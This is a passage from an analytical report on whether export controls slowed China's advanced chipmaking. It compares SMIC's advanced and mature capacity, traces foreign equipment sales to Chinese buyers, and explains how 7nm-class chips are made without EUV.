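| 2029 | About half (forecast) | "Foundational" logic capacity | US Trade Representative, in Thompson Hine |

### The comparison within SMIC

SMIC makes both advanced and mature chips, so comparing the two within the company removes differences in management and ownership. At the end of 2020 it could process 520,750 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month (KrASIA, *Chinese chipmaker SMIC posts revenue growth, but stock plunges*). Its capacity was about 1.078 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.097 million in the second (AnySilicon, *SMIC Q2 2026 Revenue Surpasses $3 Billion*). By the third quarter it had reached 1.117 million (Chinese news site 凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026), 114%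 more than at the end of 2020.

The estimates of advanced capacity date from the end of 2025 or early 2026, so the first-quarter total is the best match. SMIC doesn't publish its mature capacity separately, so the table below converts the advanced wafers into 8-inch equivalents and subtracts them from the total. The low estimate of advanced capacity is the ceiling of 20,000 wafers that Nikkei's sources gave for the whole country, and the high one is SemiAnalysis's 45,000 for SMIC. The starting figure assumes that the 15,000 FinFET wafers SMIC reported for 2020 were 12-inch.

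| | End of 2020 | Early 2026, low estimate | Early 2026, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capacity (12-inch wafers a month) | 15,000 | 20,000 (up 33%) | 45,000 (up 200%) |
| Other capacity (8-inch equivalents a month) | 487,000 | 1,033,000 (up 112%) | 977,000 (up 101%) |
| Advanced share of total capacity | 6.5% | 4.2% | 9.4% |

On the low estimate, SMIC's advanced logic capacity grew less than a third as fast as the rest of its capacity and accounted for only 2% of its expansion. On the high estimate, it grew about twice as fast as the rest and accounted for 12%. Advanced capacity would have needed to reach 30,000–32,000 wafers a month by early 2026 to grow at the same rate as the rest.

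SMIC may have slightly changed how it counts wafers. Its *2024 Annual Report* counts "standard logic" wafers, a phrase missing from the 2020 definition, although both reports convert 12-inch wafers at a rate of 2.25. A small change in the unit wouldn't matter much, because the two estimates of advanced growth are so far apart.

The move from 14nm to 7nm matters more. SMIC's 15,000 wafers in 2020 were mostly for 14nm chips, and its second-generation FinFET process had only reached risk production, a trial stage before full volume. The recent estimates mostly leave out 14nm capacity. If SMIC kept all the 14nm capacity it had in 2020, its advanced total would be 35,000 wafers on the low estimate, up 133%, and advanced logic would have grown faster than mature chips on both estimates. On the low estimate, keeping about 12,000 wafers of that capacity would be enough for advanced logic to match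 the growth of mature chips.

Wafer counts also understate how much equipment SMIC has added, because a 7nm wafer needs more machine time than a 14nm wafer. If it needs 1.5 times as much, 20,000 7nm wafers would require as much equipment as 30,000 14nm wafers, and advanced logic would have almost kept pace with mature chips even if no 14nm lines remained. This adjustment is useful for judging the controls because they restrict machines, but the true ratio could be higher or lower than 1.5. Growth in 7nm wafers alone would be a poor measure, because SMIC had almost none in 2020 and any growth rate would be enormous.

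### How the controls changed mature chipmaking

A comparison group should be unaffected by the policy, but the controls probably encouraged China to build more mature capacity. SEMI (2023), a trade association for companies that supply and run chip factories, forecast that US controls would lead China to "continue to focus government investments on mature technology". It expected China's share of world 12-inch capacity to rise from 22% in 2022 to 25% in 2026, though those figures also include memory factories. *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席* (快科技, July 2026), which summarises a Nikkei article, likewise described the controls as hindering advanced production and pushing Chinese fabs towards mature chips.

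SMIC began to shift its investment soon after the 2020 listing. Shen reported for DIGITIMES that SMIC planned to spend most of its $4.3 billion budget for 2021 on adding monthly capacity for 10,000 12-inch wafers and at least 45,000 8-inch wafers, none of it for FinFET. SMIC's chairman said US restrictions had forced the company to change its mix of capacity.

When chipmakers divert investment from advanced to mature chips, comparing the two overstates the harm from the controls because it counts the diverted money twice. Suppose a chipmaker would have spent $5 billion on each type. If the controls lead it to move $3 billion to mature chips, it will spend $2 billion on advanced chips and $8 billion on mature ones. The gap between them is $6 billion, twice the $3 billion that advanced chips lost.

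For SMIC, the distortion is probably too small to change the result. At the end of 2020, SMIC South was 20,000 wafers a month short of its target of 35,000. Completing the remaining lines at the venture's budgeted cost would have required about $5.2 billion. SMIC's 2021 plan suggests that mature capacity cost about $143,000 for each 12-inch-equivalent wafer a month. At that price, $5.2 billion would buy capacity for about 36,000 wafers a month, or 17% of SMIC's non-advanced capacity in 2020.

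If SMIC diverted all of that money, its non-advanced capacity would have grown by about 95% without the diversion, on the low estimate, instead of 112%. Advanced logic would then have needed to reach about 29,000 wafers to keep pace, still well above 20,000. Mature capacity may have cost less than the 2021 budget implies, because that budget also paid for other things. At half the price, the diverted money would have bought twice as many wafers, and advanced logic would have needed to reach about 27,000. SMIC could have diverted much more only if it would have gone far beyond its 2020 plan without the controls.

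The national figures are less clear. China's mature capacity grew by about 13% a year between 2015 and 2023 and by a forecast 12% in 2025. That shows no obvious jump after the controls, though an eight-year average could hide one. According to IC Insights, China's share of 28–65nm chips rose from 18% to 31.5% in the three years after 2020. Goujon and colleagues also found that planned capacity for analogue, power and similar chips was growing fastest at 20–40nm, just outside the US definition of advanced logic. Companies that could no longer expand at 14nm might well have moved there. But Goujon and colleagues give another reason for the growth, which is that 28nm is cheap, good enough for many cars and industrial machines, and popular for microcontrollers, which China mostly imports.

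Some of the mature expansion would have happened anyway. Ten months before the listing, SMIC said in its results for late 2019 that it would continue to expand its mature processes. The worldwide chip shortage in 2021 then gave every foundry a reason to build more mature capacity.

*Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity* (Ebrahimi 2024), published by the French think tank IFRI, finds that Chinese chipmakers spent less than the global average on manufacturing capacity and more on research. Ebrahimi takes this as a sign that the government and companies put technological catch-up ahead of expansion. But Goujon and colleagues find that Chinese mature-chip foundries invest far more relative to sales than their foreign competitors. SMIC's recent accounts fit this second finding better. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent about $4.5 billion on capital investment, or 52% of its revenue.

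The controls may have slowed SMIC's production of mature chips too, in which case the comparison would understate their effect on advanced logic. The 2020 listing also covers the American machines SMIC uses to make mature chips. In 2021 Zhao Haijun said the company could have kept up its record growth if not for US restrictions (China Daily, 2021). SMIC could therefore get machines for mature chips more easily than for advanced ones, but it still faced restrictions.

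### A small starting point and uncertain labels

A difference-in-differences comparison requires advanced and mature capacity to have grown at similar rates before the 2020 listing, but SMIC's did not. Its FinFET capacity increased by 150% in the second half of 2020, which no large mature-chip business could match. FinFET growth would have slowed even without the listing, because the first few production lines always produce a large percentage increase.

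The benchmark of 30,000–32,000 wafers is probably too low. SMIC's 2020 target for SMIC South alone was higher. Without the controls, advanced capacity would probably have grown faster than mature capacity, as new technologies usually do. By the high estimate, it did so even with the controls, but that doesn't mean they had no effect.

The two businesses also have different economics. Ebrahimi notes that older factories have often finished paying for their machines but earn thin margins, so they need financial support to expand. Their customers, such as makers of cars and medical devices, change suppliers slowly. TSMC and Samsung announced in February 2026 that they would cut some 8-inch production, and many of the affected orders moved to Chinese mature-chip foundries, according to 快科技.

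Demand from AI data centres, which need power-management and other supporting chips, has lately also supported growth in mature chips. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and Hua Hong at 102.8%, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). SMIC's orders for some power-management chips already filled its capacity through the end of 2027. Demand for 7nm chips was strong too, so data-centre demand probably doesn't explain why advanced logic would lag, but mature growth in 2026 did have causes of its own.

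The boundary between the two groups is also uncertain. SEMI's database, which Rhodium used, lists only the most advanced node at each factory. Kleinhans, Goujon and colleagues (2023), in *Running on Ice*, explain that a plant making 20nm, 45nm and 90nm chips may therefore count entirely as 20nm capacity. Advanced capacity could also be counted as mature if a company reported a plant as 28nm but used it for advanced chips too.

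SMIC has large plants where this could happen. TrendForce's list of expanding factories, reproduced by Evertiq, describes SMIC's Jingcheng plant in Beijing as 40–28nm and its Oriental plant in Shanghai as 110–28nm. It is unclear whether Jingcheng is one of the Beijing plants where SMIC has been copying its advanced process. Huali's Fab 6, which has both 7nm and 28nm lines, is a clearer case of a mixed factory.

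Even a modest labelling error would change the result. If 12,000 of the SMIC wafers counted as 28nm were actually 7nm, the low estimate would rise from 20,000 to 32,000 and advanced growth from 33% to 113%. That correction would cut SMIC's mature capacity by less than 3%. Converting a plant is also easier than building one, because neighbouring nodes share up to 80% of their technology, according to experts cited by the Congressional Research Service.

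### Advanced capacity worldwide

Comparing China with other makers of advanced chips avoids most of these problems, because both make the same kind of product. SEMI (2025) estimated that world capacity for chips at 7nm and below was 850,000 wafers a month in 2024. It forecast 982,000 in 2025, 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028.

| Year | World capacity at 7nm and below | China, low estimate | China, high estimate |
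|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 982,000 | 20,000 (2.0%) | 45,000 (4.6%) |
| 2026 | 1,160,000 | 42,000 (3.6%) | 60,000 (5.2%) |

The low estimate for 2026 is from Morgan Stanley, because Nikkei's sources gave no figure for that year, and the high estimate is again from SemiAnalysis. Morgan Stanley's own estimate for 2025 was 22,000 wafers a month. Both firms expected China's capacity to grow faster in 2026 than the world's 18% growth rate, so they expected China's share to rise. But the world was due to add 178,000 wafers a month that year, about three times China's total capacity on the high estimate.

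China had 31% of the world's foundry capacity for mature chips in 2023 but 8% at 16/14nm and below, according to TrendForce figures published by Semiconductor Digest. The 8% probably includes TSMC's 16nm factory in Nanjing, so the share held by Chinese companies would be lower. To have 8% of world capacity at 7nm and below in 2025, China would have needed about 79,000 wafers a month. TrendForce put advanced processes at about 30% of foundry capacity worldwide, but they make up between 4% and 13% of SMIC's, even if it kept all its 14nm lines.

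China's share of logic chip production was already smaller at finer nodes before most of the controls began, although effective controls would also produce this pattern. In 2019 Taiwan made 92% of the world's logic chips finer than 10nm. Mainland China made 23% of those coarser than 45nm, according to industry figures in Ebrahimi's paper. In 2021 China still had only 3% of world capacity for 10–22nm logic. As a late starter, China would have had a small share of advanced production even with unrestricted access to machines.

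The controls may also have increased capacity outside China. If Chris Miller is right that foreign companies would have built less in competition with a stronger SMIC, China's share is lower partly because those companies built more, and the comparison overstates how much Chinese production the controls prevented.

Much of the growth abroad is also at nodes that China can't yet reach. SEMI expected capacity at 2nm and below to rise from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028. That increase is more than 70% of the forecast growth in all capacity at 7nm and below. Between 7nm and 3nm, world capacity would grow by less than 120,000 wafers a month over the same three years. China aims to go from under 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, an increase equal to at least two-thirds of that growth.

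## How much foreign equipment reached China anyway

Far more foreign chipmaking equipment, by value, reached China after the 2022 controls than before them. The five largest toolmakers sold Chinese customers about $38 billion of machines and services in 2024, up from about $23 billion in 2022. Most of this equipment probably went to factories that make mature chips and memory. But China's advanced logic lines need far less equipment, so a modest share of two or three years' sales could have supplied them all.

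### The toolmakers' sales

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has the most detailed figures. The committee obtained sales data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for their financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It assumed the data were accurate and did not look for illegal sales. The committee wants much tighter controls, but its numbers come from companies that have no reason to exaggerate their Chinese business.

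China's share of the five companies' revenue rose from about 25% in 2022 to 39% in 2024. Tokyo Electron depended on China most, earning 44% of its revenue there, compared with 36% for both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Some of the growth had little to do with the controls. Toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which let them fill Chinese orders outstanding from 2021 and 2022.

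The committee also counted sales to "restricted" buyers. These are Chinese companies on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that limits American investment, or on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, plus their known affiliates. The table combines those figures with McGuire's totals for sales to China.

| Seller | Sales to China, 2024 | Sales to buyers already restricted | Share |
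|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam | Over $20 billion | $0.79 billion | Under 4% |
| ASML | Over $11.5 billion | $2.98 billion | About 26% |
| Tokyo Electron | Over $5.5 billion | $1.23 billion | 21% |
| All five | $38 billion | $5.0 billion | 13% |

The American companies' sales to buyers that were already restricted fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled. The American companies lost about $1 billion a year of this business, and the other two gained at least $2.8 billion.

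Only part of that gain replaced American machines. ASML has no American rival in scanners, so its extra sales did not fill a gap left by American companies. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies, but it accounts for less than a third of the two companies' 2024 total. The list of restricted buyers also grew. YMTC joined the Entity List in December 2022, so a machine ASML sold it in summer 2023 counts as a restricted sale, but an identical one sold a year earlier does not.

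ASML and Tokyo Electron were also selling more to China overall. Restricted buyers' share of their Chinese revenue rose by 50%, which implies that their total Chinese revenue more than doubled. McGuire reports the 50% as growth in total Chinese revenue, apparently by mistake, which makes the shift towards restricted buyers look larger than it was.

### The surge in immersion DUV machines

China bought 15–20 immersion DUV scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, then 90 in 2024, according to McGuire. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee. ASML sold 129 worldwide in 2024. If it sold about as many in 2023, China bought nearly 60 that year, and its total for 2023 and 2024 was about four times its total for the previous two years.

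The Dutch controls stopped sales of the best models. Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024. But orders for the older NXT:1980i, which mature-chip factories could still buy, nearly tripled. The 1980i can also make 7nm chips, though less efficiently.

At half their maximum speed, 90 scanners could handle about 80,000–100,000 7nm wafers a month, according to a rough estimate based on figures from the American Enterprise Institute. One scanner can expose at most about 2.4 million wafers a year. A 7nm wafer needs roughly 90–115 exposures because it goes through more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need two to four exposures each. The estimated output is roughly two to five times China's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, so the scanners China bought in 2024 alone were more than enough for its 7nm production. Many of them must have gone to other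 lines or stood idle.

China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025, and ASML's chief executive expected China to account for a little over 25% of system sales that year. These shares don't measure how many scanners China bought, because they also fall when ASML sells more EUV machines elsewhere. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute estimated that China already had several hundred immersion machines, which can keep working for years if maintained.

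### Licences for SMIC

After the 2020 listing, SMIC could still buy American equipment under licence, and the House Select Committee found that it often did. Two toolmakers supplied records of their applications to sell to SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and late 2024.

| Outcome | First toolmaker | Second toolmaker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 | 149 |
| Refused | 22 | 5 | 27 |
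| Returned without action | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| All applications | 196 | 66 | 262 |

The Commerce Department approved 57% of all applications, and 85% of those it either approved or refused. These figures support Fuller's account of loose licensing much more strongly than his interview with a single industry source does.

The licence records don't show whether the licences helped SMIC make 7nm chips, because they don't identify the machines. The committee thought it very likely that none were types needed only for advanced chips, but they could have included the many etchers, deposition machines and cleaners that work at both 28nm and 7nm. The committee also gave no yearly breakdown, so the totals don't show whether Commerce became stricter after October 2022.

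Lam's sales suggest that the main drop in supply came later. The company earned 7.5% of its worldwide revenue in 2023 from buyers that were already restricted, and about 3% in 2024. The high 2023 figure fits Fuller's report of heavy Chinese buying in the third quarter of that year.

### Buying before the rules took effect

Chinese companies usually had months of warning before new controls took effect. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement on new controls in January 2023, six months before the Japanese rules took effect and eight months before the Dutch ones. The American Enterprise Institute describes a two-year window for stockpiling, roughly the time between the 2022 controls and the Dutch government's decision in September 2024 to require export licenses for the older immersion models. The window for the best immersion models was closer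 to one year.

A stockpile can delay an export control's effect for years, but only if it includes every type of machine a production line needs. SMIC's stockpile reportedly lacked some of them, so counting only its scanners overstates how much stockpiling protected its advanced production.

### Unlisted sister factories

A group on the Entity List could also buy equipment through a factory that was not on it. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to buyers that were already restricted fell by about $900 million. Its sales to all the companies that were restricted by February 2025, including those not yet listed when they bought the machines, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The House Select Committee suspected that purchases through unlisted factories explained this shift.

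Subtracting one group from the other shows that Lam's sales to companies that the United States had not yet restricted, but soon would, grew from about $0.4 billion to about $3.3 billion. Several of the new buyers had ties to Huawei, including SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the United States added to the Entity List in December 2024. The committee said only that Lam "may have" shifted sales to substitutes. The new companies could also have been building factories for their own reasons, and not all of those factories make advanced logic chips.

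McGuire names other factories that were still unlisted in November 2025, including newer SMIC plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that the company publicly describes as 28nm. McGuire says evidence suggests these plants are working well below that node, but doesn't provide the evidence. Some Huawei-linked factories are across the street from listed ones, which would make it easy to share machines or staff. The half-ownership rule of September 2025 would not cover all of these arrangements, since Chinese companies can cooperate without formal ownership.

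### Sales through foreign subsidiaries

The toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries could sell to some listed factories until December 2024, but neither McGuire nor the House committee says how much equipment China bought this way.

McGuire argues that the December 2024 rule worked, citing lower sales by American toolmakers to restricted factories in the following three months. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the supporting passage in the House report is mainly about ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose home countries were exempt from the rule. Their sales to restricted buyers did fall in early 2025, to a level between those of 2022 and 2024, but the committee thought the two companies might have delayed some sales until later in the year.

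### Servicing by allied companies

Servicing keeps China's existing machines working. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often does it on site. McGuire reports that staff of allied companies still work at SMIC and Huawei facilities, and thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV scanners running without ASML.

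ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, and news reports in 2025 described a major upgrade there. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries, SwaySure and SiEn. The House Select Committee found that Commerce had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed. But most of what ASML sends to China comes from the Netherlands and needs no US licence, so the lack of approvals wouldn't have stopped most of its maintenance work.

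Servicing is probably the largest practical difference between the American and allied rules. If McGuire is right about China's dependence on ASML, a servicing ban would reduce China's existing capacity, while a sales ban could only limit what it adds. Nobody has tested this on a large fleet of scanners, and Chinese engineers might keep some scanners running with parts taken from others.

### Did American controls increase other countries' exports?

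*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether Chinese buyers turned to other countries when the United States tightened its rules. It used monthly exports of 32 types of product, 17 of them equipment, from January 2017 to August 2024. The exporters were the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia.

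Their method adds a third comparison to the difference-in-differences approach:

effect = (growth in controlled products sold to China − growth in the same products sold elsewhere) − (growth in uncontrolled products sold to China − growth in those products sold elsewhere)

Suppose exports of controlled machines grow by 80% to China and 10% to other countries, while exports of uncontrolled products grow by 20% to China and 10% elsewhere. Growth to China exceeds growth elsewhere by 70 percentage points for controlled machines and 10 for uncontrolled products, so the estimated effect is 60 points. Subtracting the 10 points removes any rise in Chinese demand that affects both kinds of product.

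After the controls were introduced, equipment exports to China from countries other than the United States rose by 66%, an increase of about $11.5 billion a year. Exports from the European Union rose by 139%, from Singapore by 94% and from Japan by 65%, while Taiwan's fell by 38%. The study found no statistically significant change in equipment exports from the United States, although American chip exports to China fell by about 22%.

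The timing fits both substitution and stockpiling. Exports from the other countries rose by 28% after the October 2022 rules and by 74% after the October 2023 revision, which took effect that November. The increase grew much larger about eight months after a new rule. China's total equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier, so Chinese buyers were doing more than switching suppliers.

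The 66% figure probably overstates the effect of the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of related products, the estimate fell to about 37%. The uncontrolled products are also an imperfect comparison. Most of the 17 types of equipment are more general goods such as pumps, fans, filters and measuring instruments, and a boom in Chinese factory building would raise sales of chipmaking machines faster than sales of fans. The 2023 downturn elsewhere would also have raised the estimate, because the method compares sales to China with sales to other countries.

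Customs data also record where a machine was shipped from rather than who owns the company that made it. A machine from an American company's plant in Singapore counts as a Singaporean export. Some of Singapore's 94% rise could therefore have come from American toolmakers, but the study can't separate their shipments from the rest. It also can't distinguish types of scanner or process nodes.

### What happened to listed companies' suppliers

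*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, used a database of supplier relationships to identify American companies that sold to 92 Chinese entities on US export control lists. It compared these suppliers with similar American exporters to China over the three years before and after a customer's listing.

The affected suppliers withdrew further than the rules required. Even excluding listed customers, they ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese companies than similar exporters did and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. One suggested explanation is that the suppliers feared other customers would pass their products on to the listed companies.

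The listed Chinese companies lost American suppliers but added Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue after the listings, especially those based in allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, whose scanners Chinese companies bought for years before the Dutch government restricted their export.

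These results are a weak guide to chipmaking because the study covers all industries and counts relationships without measuring their importance. A chipmaker that loses KLA and adds a local maker of cleaning machines still has the same number of suppliers, but it may no longer be able to find defects on a 7nm wafer. Also, the revenue figures cover the foreign suppliers' sales to all customers, so they don't show how much more the listed Chinese companies bought.

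### Where the machines ended up

People who think the controls worked can reply that most of this equipment went to mature-chip and memory factories, which governments had largely chosen not to restrict. Cost estimates support this. Based on SMIC South's 2020 budget of about $259,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, and allowing for up to 50% more at 7nm, the machines would cost about $4–6 billion for 20,000 wafers a month and $8–14 billion for 45,000. The five toolmakers sold China about $61 billion of equipment and services in 2022 and 2024 alone, so advanced logic could have used at most about a quarter of that.

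The list of buyers also suggests that much of the equipment went to uses other than advanced logic. SMIC's Beijing business, YMTC, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, all restricted companies, were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers. YMTC makes memory, and much of SMIC's Beijing capacity is for mature chips. The House Select Committee itself accepted that China's advanced logic capacity had grown only a little since 2020, despite the boom in equipment sales.

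Some machines went directly to companies making or developing advanced logic. PengXinWei, the Huawei-linked chipmaker, was one of the largest Chinese customers of both ASML and Tokyo Electron in 2022–2024, although the United States added it to the Entity List in December 2022. SMIC South was also among some toolmakers' main customers.

ASML's sales figures give a rough upper limit on how many scanners went to restricted companies. The American Enterprise Institute values the 90 scanners China bought in 2024 at $5–7 billion. ASML's sales to buyers that were already restricted were $2.98 billion, enough to buy 43–60% of the scanners if those buyers bought nothing else. At least 40% therefore went to companies that were not restricted at the time. Some of those companies were part of Huawei's network, so their scanners could still have been used to make chips for Huawei.

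No public record traces a machine from the seller to a particular production line. The House committee's data show who bought a machine but not which node it was used for, and the buyer can convert a 28nm line to another node or move a machine after delivery. The committee recommended that toolmakers inspect factories regularly and that the government require location tracking in suitable machines, which would make diversion easier to detect.

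The sales data are better evidence of which types of machine advanced factories lacked. By 2024 American makers of etching, deposition and inspection equipment were selling much less to restricted buyers, while ASML was still selling scanners in large numbers. That matches the reports that SMIC had spare scanners but too few of the other machines. Lam's sales show that unlisted companies could still buy American equipment until December 2024, when the United States listed many of them. Those listings may be one reason SMIC was still waiting for supporting equipment in early 2026.

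## Making 7nm-class chips without EUV machines

SMIC's reported shortage of etching and deposition machines matters more because the company has no EUV scanners. To make 7nm-class chips with immersion DUV scanners, a factory must build the finest layers in several stages, each of which takes time on etching and deposition machines as well as on the scanner. These extra stages are the most direct way the controls could reduce capacity, because the same factory processes fewer wafers and fewer of its chips work. SMIC has still introduced three 7nm-class processes since about 2021, and the latest has a slightly higher transistor density than a TSMC process that uses EUV. But SMIC has been slower than its rivals to get beyond 7nm, and nobody outside the company has a reliable figure for its yield.

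### Printing a layer that is too fine for the scanner

The finest layers of a chip consist mostly of parallel lines, and the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next is called the pitch. ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di immersion scanner can print lines as narrow as 38nm, according to its product page. With gaps of the same width, the pitch is 76nm. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5nm, so the scanner can't print them in a single exposure.

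The simplest solution is to split the pattern in two. The scanner prints every second line, an etcher carves those lines into the wafer, and the wafer goes back to the scanner for the lines in between. Each new line has to land midway between two existing ones. At a pitch of 40nm, the gaps are about 20nm wide. ASML's specification allows a misalignment of up to 2.5nm when the two passes use different scanners, which would make one gap 17.5nm and the next 22.5nm. Wires that are too close together can short-circuit. Using the same scanner for both passes reduces the misalignment to 1.6nm, but then the factory can't send the wafer to whichever scanner is free.

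For the tightest layers, manufacturers prefer a method that produces two lines from each one the scanner prints:

1. The scanner prints lines at twice the final pitch, and an etcher transfers them to a temporary layer.
2. A deposition machine covers the tops and sides of these lines with a thin film.
3. An etcher removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall on each side of every line.
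4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line.
5. An etcher uses the walls as a stencil to carve the final layer.
6. The scanner makes at least one more exposure to mark where the lines should be cut, because a circuit needs short segments.

Engineers call this self-aligned double patterning. Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the walls gives four lines for each original one. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown for SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) inferred that SMIC starts with a pitch of 128nm and quarters it to make transistor fins 32nm apart.

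Self-aligned quadruple patterning may need no more exposures than self-aligned double patterning, but it adds several rounds of deposition, etching and cleaning. Counting scanner passes therefore understates the extra work. These added steps also help explain how SMIC could have scanners to spare and still be short of capacity.

Every extra stage is another chance to ruin a chip. If each pass and its associated steps spoiled 0.5% of the chips, a figure invented for illustration, about 96% would still work after nine passes and 84% after 34. In practice, the losses may build up less evenly. According to Tom's Hardware, yield in the wiring layers can collapse suddenly once the combined alignment errors exceed what the design can tolerate.

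### From scanner passes to working chips

Two formulas connect the scanners to a factory's output:

wafers per month = scanner passes per month ÷ passes per wafer

working chips per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield

Patel and colleagues applied the first formula in 2023 to SMIC's first dedicated 7nm factory, which they had heard would have 15 advanced immersion scanners by mid-2024. The newer model can expose 330 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. Patel and colleagues halved that to 165, assuming that SMIC used twice as much light per exposure as ASML does in its ratings. One scanner would then make about 119,000 passes in a 30-day month, and 15 would make 1.78 million. At 60 passes per wafer, that is enough for 29,700 wafers a month.

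The estimate was meant to be conservative, but its assumption about machine speed was generous. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC mainly had the older NXT:1980Di, which ASML (2015) rated at 275 wafers an hour. At half that speed, the estimate would be about 24,800 wafers a month. But ASML reports that its latest immersion machines have exposed more than 6,000 wafers in a day, or 250 an hour.

| Assumptions for 15 scanners | Passes per hour | Passes per wafer | Wafers per month |
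|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 165 | 60 | 29,700 |
| Older scanner at half speed | 137.5 | 60 | 24,800 |
| More passes | 165 | 100 | 17,800 |
| ASML's best daily rate | 250 | 60 | 45,000 |
| Best daily rate and fewer passes | 250 | 50 | 54,000 |

The 100-pass row is close to the American Enterprise Institute's count of 90–115. That count covers every exposure, including coarse ones that older scanners could do, so it probably overstates the load on the best machines. Patel and colleagues considered only about 40 of their 60 passes critical. The last row roughly matches a rumour they heard from China that the factory would process 50,000 wafers a month.

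These figures also assume that the scanners run without stopping. ASML says the NXT:1980Di averages more than 97% uptime, so the error is small for a well-maintained fleet. It could be much larger if SMIC lost access to ASML's engineers.

Making the case for EUV in 2014, ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, predicted that 7nm chips would need 34 lithography steps with immersion scanners but nine with EUV, according to a press report copied to a technology forum, *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. In eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, he also said some layers could need as many as 13 immersion passes. If EUV took over 34 of the 60 passes in Patel and colleagues' calculation, the same 15 immersion scanners could support about 68,500 wafers a month at SMIC instead of 29,700.

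Van den Brink's forecast is close to an upper limit. He was promoting a machine that only ASML sells, and nobody had yet put the process he was describing into production. TSMC later found it worthwhile to make its first 7nm chips without EUV.

The first formula also applies to every other type of machine. A line with enough scanners for 30,000 wafers a month but enough etchers for only 20,000 can process 20,000. If SMIC had more scanners than it could use, EUV would have helped it mainly by removing etching and deposition steps.

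The second formula shows how strongly output depends on yield. The processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro measures 107 square millimetres, so about 595 fit on a wafer. A factory that processed 29,700 wafers a month and made only this chip would produce about 15 million working processors a month at a yield of 86%, but only 3.5 million at 20%.

### SMIC's first two 7nm-class processes

SMIC had a 7nm-class chip on sale before the 2022 controls. In July 2022 TechInsights identified the process, N+1, in a Bitcoin mining machine. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that sales may have begun as early as July 2021. Mining chips are an easy first product because they lack the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor needs. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* therefore described the chip as a possible step towards a true 7nm process.

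Some engineers doubted that SMIC's N+1 process deserved the 7nm label. Its fins were further apart than those of TSMC's 10nm process, and two other key pitches were the same as in that process, according to Design & Reuse's *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022). But its basic circuit blocks were as short, measured in wiring tracks, as those TSMC introduced at 7nm. SMIC had borrowed layout techniques from the 7nm generation without shrinking every feature.

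Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, and TechInsights found that SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, on its N+2 process with 7nm features. The chip was only 2% larger than Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made at 5nm. DIGITIMES noted that the Kirin 9000S was the first chip from an advanced Chinese process to include dense memory cells.

The Mate 60 Pro came less than 11 months after the 2022 controls, but SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, according to CSIS. It had also bought many of the machines by then. CSIS argues that SMIC was held back from making complex 7nm chips in 2021 by a lack of skill in using its equipment, not necessarily by a lack of equipment. Industry sources told CSIS that foreign advisers helped SMIC before and after October 2022, but that no Americans did after that date.

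SMIC then kept using N+2 for longer than some people expected. In 2024, Asia Times covered reports that SMIC would mass-produce 5nm chips for Huawei later that year. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall* reported that the Mate 70 Pro, Huawei's 2024 flagship, still had a 7nm-class processor.

Huawei made up for some of the delay by using a larger chip. The Mate 70 Pro's processor, the Kirin 9020, measured about 140 square millimetres, so about 450 fit on a wafer. Even at the same yield, each wafer supplied processors for a quarter fewer phones than with the Kirin 9000S.

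### What the teardowns found in N+3

SMIC's third process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor for Huawei's Mate 80 series. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) called it an extension of SMIC's 7nm technology and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

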